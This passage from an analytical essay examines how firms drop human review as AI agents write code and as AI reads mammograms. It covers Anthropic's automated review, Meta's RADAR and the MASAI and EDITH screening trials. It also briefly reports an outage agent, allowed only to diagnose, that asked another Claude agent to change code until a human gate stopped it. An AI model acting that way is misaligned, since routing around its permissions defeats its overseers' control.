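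AI agents have upset this arrangement because they write changes much faster than people can read them. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A company can slow its agents to the pace of its reviewers, or it can merge some changes that no second person has read. Some well-known companies now merge such changes, and no law prevents them from doing so for most of their code.

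### Fast failures and slow ones

Software meets most of the conditions that favoured automation in share trading. A bad change often causes crashes or error messages within minutes, engineers can usually undo it, and customers almost never ask who approved a line of code. Firms also compete on how quickly they ship new features. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, quotes a junior engineer on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes. That colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week. So in the inequality c + a > l + h, much of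 the saving c is waiting time rather than reviewers' wages.

Other failures take longer to appear. A security flaw may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it, possibly years later. A clumsy design works on the first day but makes every later change a little harder. A car lender eventually learns about its defaults, but a software company may never discover a flaw that attackers used quietly. The company therefore sees part of the effect on accuracy (a) almost at once and the rest late or never.

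Only companies that make many changes can quickly detect whether dropping reviewers affects how often code has to be reverted. Suppose 2% of changes need reverting and a company wants to detect a rise or fall of half a percentage point. By the sample-size formula, it needs about 12,300 changes with reviewers and another 12,300 without. A team that merges 20 changes a week would need nearly 24 years to collect them. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) reports that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, merged more than 30,000 changes a day into its main body of code in September 2026, up from about 2,500 in May.

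### How Anthropic released its code from review

Anthropic has described its process in unusual detail. It also sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the reviewer as the system the company runs on nearly all its own pull requests. The company profits if readers conclude that the process works, and it supplied the figures below.

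Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks coding tools, cites a later figure of more than 90% for September 2026, from Anthropic's stock-market filing.

Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, told the programmer Simon Willison in July 2026 that the move away from having people review everything had taken more than six months (Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Wu said the team was trying to reach a point where people don't need to be in the loop.

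A new automated reviewer starts in *shadow mode*. It posts comments, but a person decides whether to approve the change. Clinton writes that security staff also try to get malicious changes past it. Shadow mode improves on the car lender's lottery in one way, because the person and the machine review the same change. But the person sees the machine's comments and may stop looking for other problems.

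The team then exempts code from human review a few files at a time. Wu's test is whether the automated reviewer is catching "100% of the issues" in changes to those files. A perfect record is stronger evidence when there are more issues. A reviewer that misses one issue in ten still has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9 to the power of 30), so catching all 30 is good evidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 issues. The test also counts only issues that somebody noticed.

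After an incident, the team finds the pull request responsible, works out how the automated reviewer could have caught the problem, and adds the pull request to a permanent set of test cases. The team tests later versions of the reviewer on that set and checks that a new model does better than the old one before switching. Banks did something similar when they retrained scorecards on defaulted loans, but a software team can add its case within days of the failure.

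Important areas of the code still have *code owners*, named engineers who must approve every change. One such area is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026) also wants lawyers to judge legal risk, specialists to read security-sensitive code, and designers and product managers to judge whether a feature is good. She expects this list to change as models improve.

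People also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton does not say how large the sample is. To use invented numbers, if a machine approved 30,000 changes a day, one in 1,000 contained a flaw that a careful reader would spot, and people read a random 5% of the changes, they would find one or two of the day's 30 flaws. That would be enough to estimate the machine's error rate within a few weeks, but most of the flawed changes would go through. In the terms used earlier, people have moved from being in the loop to being over the loop.

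By October 2026, a program called a classifier sorted changes to Claude Code by risk and decided whether each one needed zero, one or two human approvers. Before that decision, several agents looked for bugs and others voted on whether each reported bug was real, and a separate security review could block the merge. Wang says the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, which leaves those changes without independent human review.

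Anthropic's whole programme took months, while some car lenders kept their mix of people and software unchanged for five years. Anthropic got feedback far faster than any lender and had a very strong commercial reason to trust its own product.

### What the success figures measure

Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Wang judges the policy by the number of reverts and incidents, reasoning that if they rise, people spend the hours they saved repairing damage.

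If merges had doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes. For users who care how often the product breaks, the total matters more than the share. The share could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to review. Agents may have lowered it by adding many small, safe changes, and the models that write the code improved over the summer. Reverts also mostly capture problems found quickly. The figure leaves out security holes that nobody has found and bugs that an agent fixes with a second change instead of a revert.

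Clinton also reports that the company tested its automated review on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that it would have caught about a third of them. That is a gain, because these bugs had got past the checks of the time. But the test leaves out bugs that human reviewers caught, since those never became incidents, so it doesn't show how many of them the automated review would have missed.

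Clinton also argues that several narrow agents do better than one general reviewer because they do not share biases and blind spots. A developer who blogs as paddo disputes this in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026). Every reviewer in Anthropic's published process is Claude, and in paddo's tests each model tended to fail in the same way from run to run. If five reviewers each miss a fifth of bugs, together they would miss about 3 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but still a fifth if their blind spots were identical.

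For five weeks paddo had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already passed. Of 51 such reviews, 29 found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. The sample is rough because the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large change supplied 12 of the 29 reviews, and some bugs may have been introduced between the two reviews. It still suggests that agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that code is sound. However, paddo proposes adding a second company's model, which takes one command to run, rather than a human reviewer.

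### Intercom and Meta

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Clinton reports that its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%, so that downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. That is a good result, but the other 81% of pull requests still had to pass human review or other checks before merging, and the company may have improved its tests at the same time. Clinton doesn't give dates or the starting level of downtime.

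*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the average change that people merged doubled in length, each developer produced 51% more changes, and reviewers got to a smaller share of them within 24 hours.

RADAR sorts changes by source. A mechanical edit, such as renaming a function everywhere, needs only one approval for the whole batch. For a change that an AI agent writes from a stored set of instructions, the instructions must have a record of no production incidents in 60 days, few reverts and few human rejections. A statistical model then scores the risk of the change, and a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that everything in it is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Agents'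 changes that pass are merged after a delay, during which a person can object. Programmers' own changes face a stricter limit, and by default only the least risky 5% qualify. Some of these merge at once and get a human review afterwards, while the safest get no human review.

Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted changes that RADAR accepted one third as often as other changes, and that these caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Most of that gap could come from how RADAR selects changes. In their example, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate about one thirteenth of the flagged group's, regardless of who reviewed them, and RADAR accepts a narrower and safer group than that. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes at random. To measure what human reviewers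 add, Meta would have to send them a random share of eligible changes and compare the two groups, as the car lender did. With up to 25,000 reviews a day, it could do so quickly.

When Meta raised the risk limit for some agents' changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues saw reverts and incidents get no worse. Human review is likely to shrink the same way elsewhere. Companies will first stop reviewing changes nobody worries about, then extend this to riskier changes when they see no harm.

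### Counting merges without a second reader

These companies are unusual, and wider measurements are harder to interpret. Amplifying's *Autonomy* samples merged pull requests written by agents in public repositories, each of which holds one project's code. The repositories belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. People had reviewed 55.7% of the 230 pull requests in the sample for May and June 2026, and 45.5% of the 268 in the sample for July and August.

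| Agent | Human-reviewed, 7 May to 5 June | Human-reviewed, 16 July to 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Jules | 37.5% | withheld |
| ZCode | not listed | 13.3% |
| Whole sample | 55.7% | 45.5% |

Chance alone would seldom produce a ten-point fall in samples of this size, though the 95% range for the fall is about 1 to 19 points. The mix of agents also changed. ZCode, whose users rarely ask for review, appears only in the later sample. For the five agents with figures in both periods, the simple average fell from 55.9% to 51.7%, less than half the headline drop, and the figure rose for two of them. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), from November, puts the figure at 44% in a sample of 268. The summer sample was the same size, so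 this may be a correction to the summer figure rather than a further decline.

The definition of review matters even more. Amplifying's *Methodology* counts a request as human-reviewed only if a person other than its author reviewed it on GitHub. Some agents open requests under their own accounts, so the programmer who asked for the work can count as the reviewer. Others open them under the programmer's name, so that programmer's review does not count, however careful it is. The tracker has no access to private code, and 13 of the 35 agents it follows leave no public trace.

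*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared pull requests in the same projects over the same period. When people worked with an agent and submitted the result themselves, 79% of merged requests had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% when people worked without an agent. When an agent's own account submitted the request, fewer than 2% of merged requests had no human response. People on these projects still checked code submitted by agents, but they usually didn't ask for a second person's review when someone had submitted an agent's work under their own name.

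Gao and colleagues also found that agent-assisted changes from newcomers, people with no earlier code in the project, received the least scrutiny, although one would expect them to receive the most. These changes were merged in about four hours on average, and 87% drew no outside response. Among human-only changes, newcomers' work drew the most reviews. Perhaps newcomers used agents mainly for trivial fixes, but the researchers did not examine the tasks.

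Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests written by AI agents, all of which had a comment from at least one person. Reviewers had visibly changed the result in 15.4%, half the time by requesting a revision and half by editing the code themselves. In 79.1% there was no sign that review had changed anything. Some of those reviewers presumably read the code and found it fine. Others may have given only nominal review, which Thoughtworks' *Human-in-the-loop theater* describes as an empty approval step in place of a real check. Anthropic's announcement of its code-review tool says that customers' pull requests often get "skims rather than deep reads".

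Review looks more useful when rejections are counted. Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799 requests in Peralta and colleagues' full set, and about 36% of the rejected requests that the researchers read had clearly failed on technical grounds. If these technical rejections are added to the merged requests that reviewers changed, review visibly affected the substance of very roughly 23% of agents' requests. Automated tests would have stopped some of these requests anyway.

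Survey evidence is even less precise. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, but Kerner's account does not suggest that agents are the only reviewers. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, sponsored the survey. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that manual checks still control what reaches users, which can also be true at companies that rely on agents for review. Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code, so many teams are probably giving up human review without deciding to.

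### What tests miss

Replacing reviewers with automated checks works only if code that passes the checks is good. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this on solutions that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a solution works. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 of the solutions as they would ordinary pull requests, without being told whether a human or an AI had written each one.

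The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. Some rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem.

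This is the best direct evidence that reviewers contribute something tests do not, but METR states that it has limits. The models had one attempt and, unlike human authors, could not respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models are far better, so the share would probably be lower today. The study also compared reviewers only with tests, while Anthropic and Meta now also use language models to check code for style and logic. The maintainers rejected a third of the human work that earlier reviewers had approved, which suggests that much of any review is one person's taste.

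Older evidence on Claude Code supports the same conclusion. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that about 45% of Claude Code's merged pull requests needed further changes, especially to fix bugs, improve documentation or follow the project's standards.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by humans from the same projects, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of human changes needed a later fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. Agents wrote most of the fixes, so the faults took less human work to repair. The study groups reviewed and unreviewed merges together, so it cannot show whether more human review would have prevented the faults. The studies by Barnett, Gao and Peralta and their colleagues all use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests assembled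 in 2025, so their results are less independent than if each had used different data.

Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms may help explain why review takes so long. According to Pipeline Mag, firms that adopted coding agents wrote about 30% more code but did not finish significantly more tasks. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, even though pull requests had not grown longer. Reviewers who were merely overloaded would probably let more code through unchanged, so it seems more likely that the drafts were worse. If so, a company that blames the queue on a shortage of reviewers and stops using them would lose the people who were sending bad work back. However, the data are observational, and firms chose when to adopt agents.

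Human review also stops failures that have little to do with the quality of the code. Anthropic has an agent that investigates outages and is allowed to write up a cause but not to change the software. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to make the fix. A person stopped the change at a review gate. A rule blocking such requests could also have stopped it, but nobody had thought to write one. Here the review was valuable purely as protection against rare shocks, h, and counting reverts beforehand would not have revealed that value. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

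### Code that a person must still approve

Laws and industry standards require some code review, though often less directly than companies assume. Meta does not use RADAR on code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on companies' financial reporting. The act requires managers to vouch for their financial controls but does not mention code review. Companies usually satisfy auditors by showing *separation of duties*, which means that nobody can both write and approve a change to an accounting system. Version 4 of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires companies to review their custom payment software before release, but it sets rules for who does the review only when the review is manual, so an automated review can meet the requirement.

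Clinton reserves human review at Anthropic for regulated or truly critical code, and according to paddo, changes to billing and the automatic updater always need a person. For customers, Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends a setting that blocks any merge without a code owner's approval. This setting ensures only that someone clicks to approve each change. An engineer who must approve 200 machine-written changes in a morning will give each one very little attention.

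Companies can also bring review back. Pipeline Mag notes that stricter approval rules after outages could explain part of the slowdown that Chen and Stratton found. An outage has an identifiable cause and angers customers, which gives managers a reason to restore sign-off that a slow decline in design quality doesn't. Companies are therefore likely to bring reviewers back for the failures that tests and rollback already handle best.

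Whether a returning reviewer can do the job depends on what people have learned in the meantime. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of Claude Code in their head. That was already true of most large programs, but reviewers used to know parts of them from reading their colleagues' changes. Adams and colleagues think Meta has lost little of this knowledge so far, because RADAR handles routine changes that teach a reader little, but they warn that this may change as RADAR handles more. Unlike the fully automated car lenders in the pandemic, a software company will still have people who could step in, but they may be reading the code for the first time during an outage.

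## Breast cancer screening: replacing the second human reader

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms in order to find cancers while they are still small. A reader, usually a radiologist, examines the X-ray image, called a mammogram. Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two readers examine each mammogram independently and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. American clinics usually rely on one radiologist. Readers *recall* women whose mammograms look suspicious for more images or a biopsy, and most of those women turn out not to have cancer.

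A programme can also fail in ways that take years to show. An *interval cancer* is one that a woman or her doctor discovers between screening rounds, after readers passed her mammogram as normal. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, so treatment can only do harm. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers can only estimate the number, by following large populations for a long time.

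Fewer than 1% of mammograms show cancer, so the second reader spends nearly all their time confirming that women do not have it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a growing tension between accuracy and the doubled labour of double reading. If AI takes over the second reading, a person still examines every mammogram, so a hospital gives up much less human review than a fully automated car lender did. The second reader is therefore a good test of whether voluntary review survives in medicine once a machine can do the same work.

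### The Swedish trial

In April 2021, Swedish researchers began MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI, and the researchers excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

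In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
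| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that readers found at screening, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. Double reading takes two readings per woman, so this reduction left about 1.1 readings per woman, and roughly nine women in ten no longer had a second reader.

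MASAI removed one of the two readers for most women and gave the remaining reader AI support at the same time. One radiologist with AI did at least as well at finding cancer as two without it. But no group had two radiologists and AI for every mammogram, so the trial did not measure whether a second radiologist still adds anything once AI is used.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering that. Two radiologists and an AI system judged the same mammograms, so differences between women could not distort the comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a 95% range from no difference to 9% more. Two radiologists plus AI found about 8% more than two radiologists alone. Adding the second radiologist to the AI therefore still found roughly 3 extra cancers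 in every 100, but it required another reading for every woman and produced more disputed cases to discuss.

The AI by itself found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists (range 7% fewer to 4% more), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. But the software replaced people only at sorting mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram the software scored above a set level went to a consensus conference, where people decided whether to recall the woman.

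### What 106,000 women could and could not prove

The rates in MASAI correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 in a trial this size could easily be due to chance. According to the sample-size formula, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to establish a difference as small as 0.21 per 1,000. That is about 55 times the 10,800 loans per group that the car lender needed to compare defaults. Recruiting that many women at MASAI's pace would take more than 18 years.

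The researchers therefore ran a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In MASAI the margin was 20%. This takes fewer women because the difference to rule out is bigger than the one researchers would otherwise have to detect. Twenty per cent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 0.35 per 1,000, and if the two methods are equal, the same formula gives about 220,000 women per group. If the new method is better, the true difference is further from the margin, so fewer women are needed. With a true reduction of 12%, which is what MASAI observed, about 82,000 per group would be enough.

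MASAI had about 53,000 women per group, so it needed some luck to pass. Gommers and colleagues put the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates at 0.88, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 1.18, the upper end of which is just below the limit of 1.20. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the range past the limit. For every million women screened, the results are compatible with anything from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more. They can reassure a screening authority that AI is not making things much worse, but they don't show whether it prevents interval cancers.

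The interval-cancer rate is also an imperfect measure of how well people or machines read mammograms. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the original readers had missed it. No reader could have caught the cancers in the first group. In German data from 2011 to 2016, screening detected only about 70% of cancers despite double reading, and some of the rest were presumably not yet visible.

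Overdiagnosis is even harder to assess. Readers found about 75 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so would have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, views the extra detection favourably because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reassuring but not decisive, since even a small invasive cancer might never have caused trouble. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the matter either, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successful detections. Sánchez notes that none of the three published MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

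By the time such results arrive, the software has changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. In a retrospective comparison, version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version would probably do at least as well in a trial, but nobody has followed 106,000 women to confirm this. A hospital that waits for such evidence on every version will always be using old software.

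### Readers who follow wrong advice

A second human reader who has not seen the first one's opinion can catch the first one's mistakes. A radiologist who sees an AI's opinion before forming their own may instead show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even against good evidence.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a good screening system's would be, and no patient depended on the answers,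 so accuracy may fall less in a real clinic.

Training may not protect them much either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had been taught about AI's weaknesses still followed a language model's bad advice. He also cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for bowel growths that can become cancer. After AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

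None of this overturns MASAI's result, because its readers were exposed to whatever automation bias the software caused and still found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI. The bias matters more for the rare shocks in h, such as a faulty update or a new X-ray machine whose images the software misreads. Under double reading, the two radiologists are unlikely to fail in the same way on the same day, but a single reader who has come to trust the software might accept its mistakes.

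The remaining reader's job also becomes very dull. Suppose screening can detect 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the software gives the top score to 87% of those cancers, and nine mammograms in ten get a lower score. Someone who reads the lower-scored mammograms without a second reader will see about one detectable cancer in every 1,200. Passing all of them without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Careful checking becomes expensive under these conditions, and a hospital could keep its first reader for decades while the review gradually became a formality.

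### The British trial

The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced a much bigger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and £11 million of public money. The announcement already described AI as letting one specialist complete the screening "safely and efficiently", although the trial is meant to test whether this is true.

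The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives the planned number as 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Recruitment began in Cambridge in November 2026. The researchers assign whole clinic days at random, in equal numbers, to three ways of reading:

- Two people read each mammogram without AI, as now.
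- One person reads it, and then AI looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
- AI reads it first. One person reads the mammograms that it rates low-risk and two people read the high-risk ones, knowing the AI's rating.

In the second and third groups, people arbitrate disagreements about recall and all mammograms to which the AI gives a very high score.

The order of reading may matter, because a person who already knows that the AI rated a mammogram low-risk can be swayed by that rating. Having the person read before the AI avoids this. The trial will record how readers behave, including the effects of time on task and batch length, though it was not designed to isolate automation bias.

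Women take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that the AI was as accurate as a human expert in tests. It also says that a human expert will look at every image and that at least two will make "final decisions about cancer detection". The quoted phrase presumably refers to decisions to recall, because under the study's design, nobody else looks at a mammogram once a single reader and the AI agree that it is normal.

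The researchers will count an AI method as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and as acceptable on recall if it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000. Results on interval cancers will come later, because the final analysis has to wait until every woman has had another round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. Enrolment is due to run until November 2028, so that analysis is very unlikely to appear before the end of 2031. Even then, with about 220,000 women in each group and interval cancers at the Swedish rate, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.34 per 1,000 or more, which is larger than the difference MASAI observed.

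In *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), an account of a BBC report by the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, trial co-leader Sian Taylor-Phillips says that increased detection could lead to unnecessary tests, or to treatment for mild disease that would never have caused symptoms. According to 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report by China's Xinhua news agency, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present method.

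### Where a reader has already gone

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, began giving low-risk mammograms to a single reader in November 2021, when MASAI was only months old. The European panel's position paper reports that detection rose by 17%, readings fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%. These figures compare one period with the next, so changes in the readers or in the women screened could explain some of the difference. In Stockholm, Capio St Göran Hospital, where ScreenTrustCAD took place, replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023.

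German clinics that use AI still have two radiologists read each mammogram independently because the national programme requires it, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. The position paper reports that detection there was 18% higher with AI. Under this rule, AI improves the results but doesn't save the second reader's time.

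A programme with two readers per mammogram can cut its human reading by at most half by removing the second reader, and MASAI's 44% reduction was already close to that limit. Any plan that cuts more must leave some mammograms that no person reads. Yao and Chae describe one such plan from Norway, based on 30,724 past examinations with a three-dimensional form of mammography. If radiologists read only the examinations that AI rated high-risk, human reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Nobody has yet tried this on patients in the Norwegian programme.

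In American clinics, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI can save labour only by speeding up that radiologist or replacing them altogether. South Korea also uses a single reader, and in the AI-STREAM study there, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women screened. This result supports buying the software to help radiologists, but it doesn't support removing them.

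### Machines that decide without a clinician

In a few other fields, regulators already let software produce a result that no clinician checks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Its main trial included 900 people with diabetes. The software flagged 87.2% of those with the eye disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. The FDA has since authorised competing products.

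ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. Radiologists report all the others. DERM, a British product that assesses photographs of skin lesions for cancer, received European certification for autonomous use in 2025.

These systems are a poor precedent for removing radiologists in general, because they close easy cases or refer patients onwards and don't settle difficult diagnoses. The eye system also fills a gap more than it displaces anyone, since family doctors can use it on patients who would otherwise need a separate visit to an eye specialist, which many never make. For those patients, an automated check that misses one case in eight is better than no check. ChestLink is closer to the situation in breast screening, because radiologists would otherwise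 have read those X-rays. But a patient X-rayed for a cough usually has a doctor who knows them and is waiting for the result, while a woman whose screening mammogram is wrongly cleared may not see a doctor about it until she finds a lump.

### What keeps the readers in place

Some human reading in breast screening is mandatory. American federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and British radiation-safety rules require a person to evaluate medical X-rays. These rules call for only one human reader, but the German programme's rules call for two. A German hospital therefore can't lawfully drop the second reader, although the bodies that run the programme could change the rules. European guidelines only recommend double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging*.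 Where a national programme has adopted double reading as its own standard, hospitals must use a second reader, even though the country chose that standard voluntarily.

Any review that the other forces sustain is voluntary.

Missed breast cancer is a common reason for malpractice claims against American radiologists. A hospital that follows the accepted standard of care has a good defence. Dropping a reader therefore raises l while the standard is double reading, but l falls once guidelines accept one reader with AI. An AI's findings can also be used against a radiologist who disagrees with them. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it, so a cautious radiologist will hesitate to overrule even an obviously false alarm. Makers of autonomous systems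 can accept liability themselves, as the company behind IDx-DR has said it does for its system's diagnoses. If other makers do the same, fear of lawsuits could become a reason to remove the reader.

American insurers pay a fee for a physician's interpretation, which a clinic would lose if it removed the physician. Payment can also encourage clinics to use software, whether or not it helps. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for an earlier generation of mammography software in the early 2000s, and most clinics adopted it. A large comparison in 2015 found that the software had not made radiologists more accurate. Since 2021, American doctors have had a billing code for eye examinations that software completes on its own, so payment for those examinations no longer depends on a specialist. These incentives are weaker in Europe's public programmes,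 because the authority that pays for the second reader also keeps the money saved by removing one.

In a survey of Dutch women published in 2021, more than three quarters opposed letting AI read mammograms with no radiologist involved. The most popular arrangement was a radiologist first and AI second, which is close to what EDITH is testing. Patients therefore seem to care much more about keeping the first human reader than the second. EDITH's opt-out rate will be better evidence than any survey because it will record what women do when they have an actual appointment. Women who leave a public programme mostly go unscreened. British screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year, so if the benefit were spread evenly, a 1% fall in attendance would lead to about 13 more deaths a year. Even if AI read mammograms slightly better, adopting it could therefore do more harm than good if it put women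 off screening.

**Professional control.** Radiologists write the practice guidelines, run the screening centres and lead most of the trials. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI, describes one system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, so the profession has been open with its members about the competition. Fiona Gilbert, the Cambridge radiologist who leads EDITH with Taylor-Phillips, says it aims to make reading more efficient, with doctors still acting as the check. Professional control probably shapes the change more than it prevents it, since radiologists have little reason to fight for the most tedious part of their work as long as they have plenty of other work.

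### A shortage in place of a competitor

Radiologists do have plenty of other work. Gilbert told the BBC that Britain has a "huge shortfall" of radiologists, while the number of imaging examinations grows by 8% a year. German programmes also lack readers, and new guidelines that extend screening to younger and older women will add to the work. If mammograms increased as fast as imaging in general, the extra work would cancel a 44% saving in less than eight years. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

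Like rivalry, a shortage of radiologists makes keeping a reader harder to justify. In the inequality c + a > l + h, a hospital that can hire freely saves a wage when it drops a reader. A hospital that can't fill its posts saves the radiologist's hours, which are worth more than the wage because they could be spent diagnosing patients who already have symptoms. The British government used this argument when it announced EDITH, saying that success could free hundreds of specialists to see more patients. The argument is persuasive for the health service, and nobody has to lose a job over it, whereas no lender would have defended automation by saying how busy its underwriters were elsewhere.

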